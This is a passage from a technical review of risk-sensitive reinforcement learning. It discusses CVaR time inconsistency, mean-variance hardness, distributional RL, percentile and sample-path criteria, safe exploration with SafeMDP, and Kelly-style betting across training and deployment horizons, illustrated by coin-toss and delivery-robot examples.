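Suppose a coin pays 10 on heads and the game then ends. On tails it pays nothing, and the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The agent wants the highest CVaR at α = 0.5. Before the toss, the worst half of its runs are those that begin with tails, so its CVaR is the mean payoff after tails. That is 1.5 with the gamble and 1 with the sure payment, so the best plan is to gamble. After tails, however, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes pay 0, so an agent that applies the same criterion again takes the sure 1.

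The Bellman equation lets an agent find the best action in a state without considering what would have happened elsewhere. With CVaR judged from the start, the best action after tails can depend on what heads would have paid. If heads paid 1 instead of 10, the sure payment would be better, with a CVaR of 1 against 0.5 for the gamble, even though the options after tails would be the same.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) give an example with costs in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR). In half of the runs, the agent incurs a discounted cost of 0.4 that it can no longer avoid. In the other half, it can incur either no cost or a discounted cost of 0.2. At α = 0.5 both plans have the same CVaR, because the cost in the worst half of the runs is 0.4 either way. A plan that includes the unnecessary cost of 0.2 can therefore be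 optimal at the start.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming solves a problem backwards from the last step using a Bellman equation. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which features of the return it can optimise exactly, for finite horizons without discounting. They show that a suitable criterion must have two properties:

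1. Independence: if the criterion ranks one distribution of returns above another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the ranking.
2. Translation: adding the same constant to every return must not reverse the ranking.

With independence, the agent can choose the best action in each state separately, and with translation, it can ignore the rewards it has already collected. CVaR has the translation property but not independence, as the example of the coin that pays 10 on heads shows. Quantiles also lack independence.

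Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any continuous criterion with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function. Marthe and colleagues prove that only linear and exponential utilities also have the translation property. The mean and the entropic criterion are therefore the only continuous criteria that dynamic programming can optimise exactly, apart from those that always produce the same ranking as one of these two.

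The result applies to the sum of whatever rewards the agent receives. If the rewards are changes in wealth, the logarithm of wealth fails the translation property, because a bettor with an extra million in the bank should accept larger bets. If the rewards are changes in log wealth, the objective is an ordinary mean, which satisfies the property.

Dynamic programming can compute the mean and mean square of the return for any fixed policy, and these give the variance. But it can't find the policy with the best mean-variance score by choosing the best-scoring action in each state.

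### Adding the reward so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott repaired the problem for CVaR with a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a return R that the agent wants to be large, the formula is

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)⁺]/α },

where (y − R)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold y, or zero if there is none. The best threshold is the α-quantile of the return.

For a fixed y, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its total reward falls short of y. This is an ordinary expectation of a quantity determined at the end, and it has a Bellman equation if the state includes how much reward the agent still needs to reach y. That amount starts at y, and the agent subtracts each reward as it arrives. An outer search then finds the best y.

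In the example above, the best threshold is 3. After tails, the agent still needs 3. Its expected shortfall is 2 if it takes the sure payment and 1.5 if it gambles, so it gambles, as planned. The plan remains optimal as long as the agent keeps its threshold and doesn't recompute the CVaR of what is left. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could choose the threshold directly instead of α, which would remove the need for the outer search.

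The method was tested on a casino game in which a gambler starts with 5 and plays five rounds at even money. She has an 80% chance of winning each round and can stake any whole number up to her current capital. The best policy was computed for several levels of α, and each policy was simulated 100,000 times. The table shows the estimated CVaR of final capital for four of these policies.

| Policy optimised for | CVaR at α = 0.877 | CVaR at α = 0.416 | CVaR at α = 0.147 | CVaR at α = 0.025 |
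|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.877 | 36.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.416 | 17.18 | 9.63 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.147 | 7.66 | 7.28 | 5.96 | 0 |
| α = 0.025 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At α = 0.877 the gambler stakes everything each time and ends with either 160 or nothing, while at α = 0.025 she never bets. The Kelly fraction in this game is 60%, however much she wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

The method requires a lot of computation because the extra state variable is continuous. Even if the variable is rounded, 100 states and 1,000 possible values of the remaining threshold give 100,000 combined states. The outer search adds more computation, since each threshold it tries requires solving a whole MDP. In the casino game, the threshold, expressed as a cost, could lie anywhere between 0 and 400. The function that the search optimises can also have several local optima.

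*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) extends this approach to learning from experience. Its version of Q-learning rounds the remaining budget to a grid, learns a value for each combination of state, action and budget, and then searches for the best starting budget. The values converge with probability one to the solution of the rounded problem, under conditions that include trying every action in every state infinitely often.

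Other methods instead express CVaR as the lowest mean an adversary can produce by raising the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines the limits of splitting this version of the problem into separate steps.

Changing the criterion is another way to get a Bellman equation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the next reward plus the value of what follows. This is not the CVaR of the whole return, and it gives poor results in the coin toss. When α is at least 0.5, each round multiplies the value by 1 + F(0.5 − 0.45/α), where F is the fraction staked. The agent never bets if α is below 0.9, even over a million rounds, and stakes everything if α is above 0.9, which ruins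 it in almost every long run.

### Why mean-variance problems are hard

Knowing the reward so far also helps with mean-variance criteria. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example in which the agent can take a sure 0 or a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it takes the risk, it can then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If the agent knows its first reward, it can choose the opposite and always end with a total of 1. Without that knowledge, it can avoid variance only by taking the sure 0.

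Even with a running total, the variance is hard to optimise. It equals E[R²] − (E[R])², and the squared mean depends on all runs at once, so the agent can't assign the variance to individual steps.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any policy can meet given limits on the mean and variance is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also give efficient solutions to many problems that have none so far. Their proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which becomes very hard for long lists of large numbers. The agent has a 50% chance of stopping immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise it goes through the list and either adds or subtracts each number. The variance can be zero only if the total is 0 in every run, which requires an equal split. With 3, 5 and 8, for example, the agent can add 3 and 5 and subtract 8.

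The problem is easier if rewards are small whole numbers, because there are fewer possible totals. For this case, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that approximates the best trade-off between mean and variance, and whose running time grows polynomially with the largest reward. However, the problem remains NP-hard even with small numbers if the policy cannot depend on the running total.

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) revisits the problem and reports a lack of efficient approaches for accumulated rewards. Unless P = NP, any new algorithm must be slow in some cases or return a policy that may not be optimal.

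### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, not just the mean as ordinary Q-learning does. If Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + Z(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. The algorithm adds the reward to every possible later return, and mixes the results according to the probabilities of the next states.

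The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the horizon, so practical algorithms have to approximate their distribution. A common method keeps N equally likely values at evenly spaced quantiles. Marthe and colleagues prove that the resulting error in CVaR is at most proportional to H²/(αN), where H is the horizon. They checked this with N = 1,000 on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The error grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound does, but was several times smaller.

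Verbruggen and colleagues describe using the distribution in the objective as an effective way to handle non-ergodic problems. Its effectiveness depends on how the agent uses the distribution. The table of two coin tosses uses the exact distributions, yet maximising the mean, the median and CVaR still leads to different stakes. An agent that knows the full distribution and maximises its mean stakes everything, just like an agent that knows only the mean.

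Choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state doesn't solve the problem either. In the example with the coin that pays 10 on heads, an agent that does this will take the sure 1 after tails, even if it knows every distribution exactly. Its CVaR from the start is then 1, when it could have been 1.5.

Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional learning doesn't extend the set of criteria that dynamic programming can optimise exactly, but that it has other advantages. They cite experiments in which learning the distribution made training more stable, and others in which choosing actions by a risk-sensitive feature led to a higher expected return, perhaps because it changed how the agent explored.

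### Learning from the worst runs

CVaR is also harder to estimate than the mean, because it averages only the worst fraction α of runs. With α = 0.05, only 50 runs in a batch of 1,000 enter the average, so an agent needs 20,000 runs to average over 1,000 of them. The other 95% are used only to locate the quantile that separates the worst runs from the rest.

The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR has the same limitation. It adjusts the probabilities of the actions taken in the worst runs according to how bad those runs were, and ignores all other runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that this can slow learning considerably, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". If the agent discovers a much better strategy in a few runs, those runs are unlikely to be among the worst, so it probably learns nothing from them.

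*Return Capping* (2025) caps high returns at a threshold y instead of discarding them. Because y − (y − R)⁺ is the smaller of R and y, the threshold formula implies that, for a fixed y, maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the expected value of the capped return. A run that ends above the cap counts as y, so the agent can still learn that it was better than a run below the cap. In the coin toss, a cap also stops a few extremely lucky runs from dominating the average.

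The threshold formula also makes learning harder because the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode. The 2026 paper describes a remedy in which the reward at each step is the change in the capped running total. These rewards add up to the capped return, but the agent receives feedback earlier. The paper's own proposal is to add quantile gradients to the CVaR update.

### CVaR in average-reward problems

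*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also applies CVaR to systems that run without end. It minimises the CVaR of the single-step cost under the system's stationary distribution. This differs from the CVaR of the accumulated cost because it ignores the order in which costs occur.

For example, the machine from the start of the report breaks with probability 0.1 and recovers with probability 0.5. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the machine would still work five sixths of the time and have the same one-step CVaR. But its average outage would last 20 steps instead of 2, which matters to an owner who needs regular income.

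The algorithm updates three estimates after every step. The first is the cost level that only the worst fraction α of steps exceed. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.9 units when the cost is above it and falls by 0.1 units otherwise, so it settles where 10% of costs are higher. The second is a Q-table based on how far costs exceed this level. The third is the policy, which moves slowly towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

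The first experiment had two states with two actions each, and α was 0.1. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times for a million steps each. The initial greedy policy had a CVaR of 2.21. In all 30 runs, the algorithm found the best of the four deterministic policies, which had a CVaR of 0.73. The policies it actually followed still explored a little and had an average CVaR of 0.81.

This shows that the algorithm can find the right policy, but not that CVaR was needed to find it. The policy with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest average cost, about 0.11 per step compared with 0.42 for the initial policy. An ordinary average-cost algorithm should therefore find it too.

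Wang and colleagues prove that the estimated cost level and Q-values track the correct values for the changing policy. They prove that the policy itself converges only under the assumption that it gets close enough to a locally optimal policy late in training. The proof for the Q-values also requires one state to account for more than half of all steps under every policy. Their second test, on when to replace a machine, doesn't meet this condition, but they report that their algorithm came closer to the best CVaR on average than Rojas and Lee's (2025) earlier method. That method has a stronger guarantee, because it converges to the best possible CVaR, but it requires the agent to keep updating all actions at comparable rates.

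A one-step criterion suits the coin toss poorly. Raw changes in wealth have no useful stationary distribution when the stake is positive. Changes in log wealth do, but an agent that applies the criterion to them never bets at any α up to 0.9, because the criterion gives too much weight to individual losses that would average out over a long run.

### Spread across runs and growth along one run

The CVaR, quantiles and variance of final wealth describe how runs of a fixed length differ. When wealth compounds, some of these criteria lead to the same stake as maximising the growth rate, although none of them measures the growth of a single run.

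If the coin toss lasts an even number of rounds and the bettor stakes a constant fraction of wealth, the median run has equally many heads and tails. Its growth rate is exactly the expected change in log wealth per round, so maximising the median gives the Kelly fraction. Maximising other fixed quantiles gives fractions that approach the Kelly fraction as the number of rounds grows.

An agent that can change its stake between rounds can achieve a higher median over a short game. With a wealth of 100 and two rounds, it should stake about 45% first. After heads it has 122.7 and stops betting. After tails it has 81.8 and stakes everything, which leaves it with 122.7 if the second toss is heads and 49.1 if it is tails. It ends with 122.7 in three quarters of runs, so its median is 122.7, compared with 101.3 at a constant stake of 25%.

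This advantage can't increase the long-run growth rate. The expected ratio of any bettor's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is 1, so no bettor can be at least four times as rich as the Kelly bettor in more than a quarter of runs. A rival's median is therefore at most four times the Kelly bettor's upper quartile, whose growth rate approaches 0.62% a round.

Maximising the CVaR of final wealth also leads to the Kelly fraction if the stake is constant and the horizon is long. The mean of the worst tenth of runs lies between half the 5% quantile and the 10% quantile, and both quantiles eventually grow at the same rate as a typical run. At α = 0.1, the best constant stake is zero for games of up to about 250 rounds, roughly 14% for 1,000 rounds and 22% for 10,000.

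Verbruggen and colleagues suggest that penalising variance approximately maximises growth in multiplicative processes. This works if the agent maximises the mean percentage return minus half its variance in each round, which gives almost exactly the Kelly fraction. But it fails if the agent applies a fixed penalty to the variance of final wealth, because at any constant positive stake that variance eventually grows at least as fast as the square of the mean. The penalty then outweighs the mean, so the best constant stake approaches zero as the game gets longer.

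## Failures that cannot be undone and regions that cannot be left

The average over runs is misleading in the coin toss because wealth compounds. It can also be misleading when rewards add up, if a single event can end the rewards or trap the agent somewhere for good. In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery, minus one for every step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route avoids the crowd and takes 20 steps.

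The robot earns about 89 points per trip on average by the direct route (99% of 90) and 80 by the safe one. The direct route is also twice as fast, so at first the robot earns more than twice as many points per step by taking it. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and will then earn nothing more.

### How the horizon changes the best route

The robot completes its k-th direct trip with probability 0.99^k. Its expected return over T steps, or T/10 trips, is therefore

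90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(T/10)) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^(T/10)).

This can never exceed 8,910 points, while the safe route earns 4T points.

| Steps T | Expected points, direct route | Points, safe route | Chance that the direct route earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 852 | 400 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5,649 | 4,000 | 64% |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 8,910 | 40,000 | 1% |

The safe route has the higher expected return beyond about 1,900 steps. In a single run, the direct route is more likely than not to earn more up to about 1,500 steps, so both comparisons switch to the safe route at similar horizons. In the coin toss, by contrast, expected return becomes a worse guide as the horizon grows, because the full stake still has the higher expected return while its chance of finishing ahead shrinks.

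The robot therefore needs a horizon that matches how long it will be used more than it needs a new objective. If it trains in episodes of 1,000 steps, it will learn to take the direct route, but a robot that takes that route for 10,000 steps has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving.

Even over a long horizon, if the robot knows how much time is left, the policy with the highest expected return takes the safe route until about 800 steps remain and then switches to the direct route. It switches because an intact robot has no value once rewards stop being counted, and it loses the robot in more than half of all runs. Awarding about 4,900 points for a working robot at the end is enough to make the safe route best throughout.

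Discounting shortens the effective horizon. If the robot receives its points at the end of each trip, the discounted returns are:

| Discount factor per step | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 359 |
| 0.999 | 4,443 | 3,958 |
| 0.9995 | 5,935 | 7,958 |

The robot prefers the safe route only when the discount factor is above about 0.9992. At 0.99, the value Baumann and colleagues used in their control tests, it takes the direct route no matter how long it will be in service. Average-reward reinforcement learning fails in the coin toss but gets this problem right, because the direct route averages zero points per step in the long run and the safe route averages 4.

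### When every option carries some risk

The effect of using the logarithm depends greatly on what the robot loses when it is destroyed. If it keeps the points it has earned, their logarithm is finite, and maximising the expected logarithm only makes the robot more cautious. For example, a robot that starts with 100 points switches to the safe route at a horizon of about 1,040 steps instead of 1,900.

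If destruction also wipes out the robot's points, any route that risks it has an expected logarithm of minus infinity, as with total losses in the coin toss. Maximising the expected logarithm therefore rules out the direct route. If the safe route also has a tiny chance of destroying the robot, both routes score minus infinity, so neither is acceptable and the logarithm can't rank them.

The long-run average has the same weakness, even if the robot keeps its points. Suppose the safe route has a 0.01% chance of destruction per trip. Both routes then average zero points per step in the long run, although the direct route is a hundred times more dangerous per trip. Their expected total returns still differ, at 8,910 points for the direct route and about 800,000 for the safe one. Both totals are finite because every robot eventually fails. When some risk is unavoidable, a criterion that counts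 how much the agent earns before failure is therefore more useful than one that depends only on whether failure is possible.

### Regions with different long-run averages

Every robot that keeps taking the direct route ends in the same state. In other problems, an agent ends up in one of several regions by chance, so the long-run average reward differs randomly between runs.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 4 per step, or cross a bridge. The bridge leads with equal probability to a rich region that pays 10 per step or a barren one that pays nothing, and the agent can leave neither. Crossing has an expected average reward of 5 per step, so an agent that maximises the expected average crosses. But no run averages 5, and half of the runs average zero. A longer horizon doesn't help, because a run that reaches the barren region stays there.

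Maximising the expected growth rate does not solve this problem either. Suppose the agent's log wealth rises by 0.01 per step if it stays. If it crosses, it is equally likely to land in a region where log wealth rises by 0.05 per step or one where it falls by 0.02. Crossing has the higher expected growth rate, 0.015 per step, so an agent that maximises expected log wealth over a long horizon crosses. In half of all runs, its wealth then shrinks towards zero. Maximising expected log wealth is best for almost every run only if the agent's choices don't leave its long-run growth rate to chance, as in the weakly communicating problems described earlier.

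Baumann and colleagues give a related example in which the robot may start work in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. They warn that optimising the average over both places may favour a policy that is suboptimal in each. This can happen if the robot doesn't know where it is. Suppose three routes earn 9, 7 and 4 points per step in the town and 0, 3 and 4 in the city. The second route has the highest average, 5, but is not the best in either place. If the robot can tell which place it is in, maximising expected return already gives the best route in each, so the problem here is missing information rather than the use of an expectation.

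### The chance of reaching a target

If an agent has only one run, its designer may want a good chance of an acceptable average rather than the highest expected one. Filar, Krass and Ross (1989), in *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, replaced the expected average with a target k and a probability α. They asked whether any policy gives

P(long-run average of the run ≥ k) ≥ α.

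In the bridge example, the answer depends on the target:

| Target average per step | Chance of reaching it by staying | Chance of reaching it by crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Above 4, up to 10 | 0 | 50% |

An agent that needs an average of 3 should stay, although crossing has the higher expected average. An agent that needs 6 should cross.

Filar and colleagues show how to solve the general problem when there are finitely many states and actions. They rely on a result by Ross and Varadarajan that divides the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, plus a set of states that it can't keep visiting forever. Whatever its policy, almost every run eventually settles in one region. The solution then has three steps:

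1. Find the best long-run average that the agent can achieve by staying in each region.
2. Give every step a reward of 1 in regions where this average is at least k, and a reward of 0 everywhere else.
3. Maximise the ordinary expected average of these new rewards. The maximum is the highest possible chance of reaching the target.

The third step works because the average of the new rewards over a run is 1 if the run settles in a good enough region and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of settling in such a region. The resulting policy needs neither randomness nor memory. It steers towards the good regions and follows the best policy within whichever one it reaches.

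As the target for the long-run average rises, the highest achievable probability of meeting it falls in steps, which occur only at the regions' best averages. A designer can therefore list every trade-off between target and probability and choose one. If the agent can get from any state to any other, there is no trade-off, because a single policy reaches the best possible average in almost every run and no policy has any chance of exceeding it. A designer's attitude to risk in the long-run average therefore matters only if the agent has to choose between regions.

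The criterion does not measure how far a run falls short of its target. Suppose the target is 5. One option gives an average of 10 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, and another gives 10 with probability 49% and 4.9 otherwise. The first option ranks higher under the criterion, although the second is almost as likely to succeed and far better when it fails. CVaR would reflect the size of the shortfall.

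### Limits that hold in almost every run

Some designers want to maximise reward while keeping a quantity such as wear or fuel use below a limit. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan apply the limit to almost every run rather than to the average over runs.

Suppose that at each step a machine can work, which earns 10 and causes 10 units of wear, or rest, which earns nothing and causes no wear. Switching between the two takes one step, which earns nothing and causes 5 units of wear. Average wear must not exceed 5 units per step. One policy is to toss a fair coin at the start and then either work forever or rest forever. Its expected average wear is 5, so it meets the limit in expectation, but each machine has a 50% chance of wearing at twice the permitted rate.

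To meet the limit in almost every run, a policy has to divide its time between the two modes within each run. If the machine switches modes with a small probability ε at each step, it spends half its time in each. Its wear then averages exactly 5 in almost every run, and its reward averages 5 − 5ε. A smaller ε gives a better reward, but at ε = 0 the machine never switches, so it exceeds the limit if it started out working. Such policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best reward of 5 without reaching it.

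Ross and Varadarajan prove that such nearly optimal stationary policies exist whenever the agent can get from any state to any other and some policy meets the limit. They also give a linear programming algorithm for finding them. If the limit is on the expected cost instead, even a nearly optimal stationary policy may not exist.

In this example, a policy that changes over time can reach the best reward exactly by making each stay one step longer than the last, because changeovers then become too rare to affect the average. A proof in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) uses a similar idea. Its policy uses a sequence of strategies, each for long enough to outweigh the fluctuations when the next begins, so that almost every run reaches the desired averages.

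### Exploring only where return is possible

These methods assume that the designer knows which states are dangerous or impossible to leave. A learning agent often has to find this out, and ordinary exploration includes trying actions that may be fatal. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proposed an algorithm called SafeMDP that enters a new state only if it meets three conditions:

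- The state is safe, meaning that an unknown safety score is above a threshold there.
- The agent can reach the state from those it already considers safe.
- The agent can get back to those states along a safe path.

The agent starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It models the safety score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at unvisited states from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. At each stage, it picks the most uncertain safe state that could help it classify more states as safe, takes the shortest safe path there and measures the score.

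Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and that the safety score varies smoothly within known bounds. It doesn't cover actions with random outcomes, such as the delivery robot's trip through the crowd.

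They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25° as a precaution. One corner contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without the return condition | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
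| Exploration without a safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without favouring states that could expand the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The test supports the return condition, since a rover that checked only the slope of its next move obeyed the limit and still got stuck. It does not confirm the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues used much less cautious settings than the theorem requires. Their agent treated a move as safe if its estimated score was about 1.4 standard deviations above the threshold. With a 5% permitted chance of failure, the theorem's formula would require a margin of well over a thousand standard deviations by the end of the 525 measurements. The researchers also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration.

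An earlier method by Moldovan and Abbeel also required that the agent could recover from every state it visited, but it solved a large linear program at every step. Its Mars test used cells 20 metres wide, compared with one metre for SafeMDP. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extends SafeMDP to cases where a state's safety changes over time.

Requiring a way back prevents some worthwhile one-way moves. In the bridge example, an agent with this rule would never cross, even if both regions on the other side gave a reward of 10 per step. The rule suits exploration, when the agent doesn't yet know what lies beyond the bridge. Once it knows, it can compare the regions by one of the criteria above.

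### Objectives that depend on the number of runs

Some objectives depend on how an agent divides its time between states rather than on a sum of rewards. For example, an exploring robot might try to visit all rooms equally often, and another might try to imitate how a person moves around a building. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti et al., 2022) shows that researchers usually optimise such objectives as if the agent had infinitely many runs, which can lead to large errors when it has only a few.

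If d is the share of time that one run spends in each state and f is the score, the two objectives are

f(E[d]) for infinitely many runs, and E[f(d)] for one run.

The first averages the runs and then scores the average, while the second scores each run separately. If f is linear, as it is for a sum of rewards, the order makes no difference.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, use an example in which the agent moves to one of two states and stays there forever. If the score is the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state, a lower score means more even coverage. An agent that chooses at random spends half its time in each state on average, and that average scores ½. But in any single run it spends all its time in one state, which scores 1. If the agent combines its visits from K runs,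 the expected score is ½ + 1/(2K), so it needs ten runs to reach 0.55.

Santos and colleagues credit Cyrus Derman with first pointing out this difference in 1970, and work out when it disappears for infinitely long runs. For long-run averages, the number of runs doesn't matter if every policy leads to a single recurrent class and f is continuous and bounded, because the shares of time converge to the same values in almost every run. With several recurrent classes, the number of runs can matter, as in the example. With discounting, it can matter even with one class, because the early steps of each run count most and chance variation in them never averages out.

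A policy for a single run may also need memory. To visit all rooms equally often, an agent has to keep track of where it has been. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), the agent keeps a running discounted count of its visits and treats it as part of the state. This gives an ordinary MDP in which the agent is scored only at the end, but the number of possible counts grows very quickly with the horizon. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for smooth, convex scores.

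The agent therefore plans only for the situation it is in. Before each action, it runs a tree search that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones. Santos and colleagues compared this search, using 4,000 simulations per step, with the best policy for infinitely many runs. On a single run, the search scored clearly better in eight of nine tests and similarly in the ninth. On the exploration task in the Frozen Lake grid world, for example, the search scored 0.40 and that policy scored 0.48, where lower is better.

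The discount factor in these tests was 0.9, so the first 22 steps of a run account for about 90% of its score. The results therefore show an advantage in short single runs but provide little evidence about long ones. The method also requires a simulator of the environment, and counting visits becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

Scoring each run separately still leaves an expectation over runs, which matters if the score is wealth. In the coin toss with everything staked, let d be the shares of heads and tails over T rounds. From a starting wealth of 1, final wealth is

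f(d) = 1.5^(T × share of heads) × 0.6^(T × share of tails).

In this game, the single-run objective E[f(d)] is expected wealth, 1.05^T, which favours staking everything. The objective for infinitely many runs, f(E[d]), is the wealth from equal shares of heads and tails, 0.9^(T/2), which is also the wealth of a typical run. If the score is the logarithm of wealth, f is linear in the shares and the two objectives are equal.

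## The approaches compared: horizon, convergence and cost

The criteria in the previous sections give different stakes in the coin toss, and some of these stakes also depend on the number of rounds, T.

Expected wealth, expected log wealth and expected power utility each have an optimal stake that does not depend on the horizon, because each round multiplies wealth by an independent factor.

A low quantile behaves differently because luck matters less in a long game. Over T rounds, log wealth rises by about T(0.05F − 0.101F²) on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45F√T. A low quantile lies some number |z| of standard deviations below the average (1.645 for the 5% quantile). An agent that maximises it therefore maximises

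T(0.05F − 0.101F²) − 0.45|z|F√T.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

F = 0.247 − |z|/(0.45√T),

or no bet at all if this is negative. The 0.247 is the growth-optimal stake in this approximation, and the other term is a deduction for bad luck that shrinks as the game gets longer.

An exact count of heads gives almost the same rule. More heads means more wealth at any positive stake, so the run at the 5% quantile of wealth is also at the 5% quantile of heads, with about T/2 − |z|√T/2 heads. The best stake for a given share of heads is 4.5 times that share minus 2, so the best stake for this run is about 0.25 − 2.25|z|/√T.

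| Criterion | Stake at T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected log wealth | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Power utility, θ = −1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 25% quantile | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 13% | 21% |
| 1% quantile | 0 | 8% | 20% |

After 1,000 rounds, a 13% stake multiplies wealth by about 5.8 at the 5% quantile, compared with 1.5 at the Kelly fraction. But it multiplies median wealth by about 120, compared with nearly 500 at the Kelly fraction.

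### How long an advantage takes to show

After about 320 rounds, a Kelly bettor's expected cumulative log growth equals its standard deviation, and the bettor has about an 84% chance of being ahead of someone who never bets. Raising that chance to 95% takes 1.645² times as many rounds, or about 870.

An agent that maximises the 5% quantile starts betting at a much shorter horizon, about 220 rounds, because small stakes have less variation relative to their mean growth. The standard deviation of the change in log wealth per round is about nine times its mean for a tiny stake and 18 times at the Kelly fraction. A tiny stake therefore needs about a quarter as many rounds as the Kelly fraction to have the same probability of being ahead.

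A bettor staking half the Kelly fraction needs about 390 rounds. The full Kelly bettor eventually overtakes the half-Kelly bettor, but needs about 3,500 rounds to be ahead with 95% probability, even if both bet on the same tosses.

Power utility gives the same stake as a low quantile only if θ changes with the horizon. For the 5% quantile, θ must be about −0.88 at 1,000 rounds and −0.17 at 10,000. An agent whose θ was chosen for a short game will therefore be more cautious than intended in a long one.

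### Training on one horizon and using the agent on another

When the criterion depends on T, an agent can learn the right policy for its training episodes and still do badly in use. Suppose an agent learns to maximise the 5% quantile in games of 200 rounds. It learns never to bet, so it earns nothing if it then plays for 10,000 rounds.

An agent trained on 1,000-round games learns to stake 13%. If it then plays 10,000 rounds, its wealth at the 5% quantile is less than 1/500 of what it would be with the 21% stake that suits that horizon. The opposite mistake is less harmful here. Staking 21% in a 1,000-round game multiplies wealth at the 5% quantile by about 3, instead of a possible 5.8.

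An agent whose reward is the change in log wealth doesn't have this problem in the coin toss, because the best stake for a one-round episode also maximises long-run growth. But it needs longer episodes if its actions affect later growth. Additive rewards can also require a long horizon. For example, the delivery robot's best route changes at a horizon of about 1,900 steps.

The scale of wealth can also change between training and use. Baumann and colleagues note in their tutorial that training on longer episodes covers a fixed horizon and a fixed range of wealth. A Kelly bettor typically has about 500 times its starting wealth after 1,000 rounds, which may be far outside the range its network was trained on. Rescaling wealth before each decision solves this in the coin toss, because the best fraction to stake is the same at every level of wealth. In a game with a table limit, rescaling would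 hide the agent's level of wealth, which matters because a rich agent should stake a smaller fraction than a poor one.

### What a discount factor does to growth

Discounting shortens an agent's effective horizon, since rewards more than a few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count.

In the coin toss, a 25% stake is best for every discount factor γ if the agent's reward is the change in log wealth. This is because the expected discounted return at a constant stake F is g(F)/(1 − γ), where g(F) is the growth rate, so the same stake maximises both.

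The discount factor matters when later growth requires a sacrifice now. Suppose an agent can give up 10% of its wealth once to raise its log growth by 0.001 in every later round. The sacrifice lowers log wealth by 0.105, so the agent recovers the loss after 106 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds the sacrifice has multiplied its typical wealth by about 2.4. But an agent that discounts accepts only if γ is above about 0.9906, so it refuses at the common setting of 0.99.

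Discounting also affects the algorithm in *Beyond expected value*, which adds a growth term to Q-learning. The growth term in its objective doesn't depend on γ, but the discounted return from a steady reward is ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. Changing γ therefore changes the balance between return and growth, so a user would have to choose the weight λ again.

### Deriving discounting from growth

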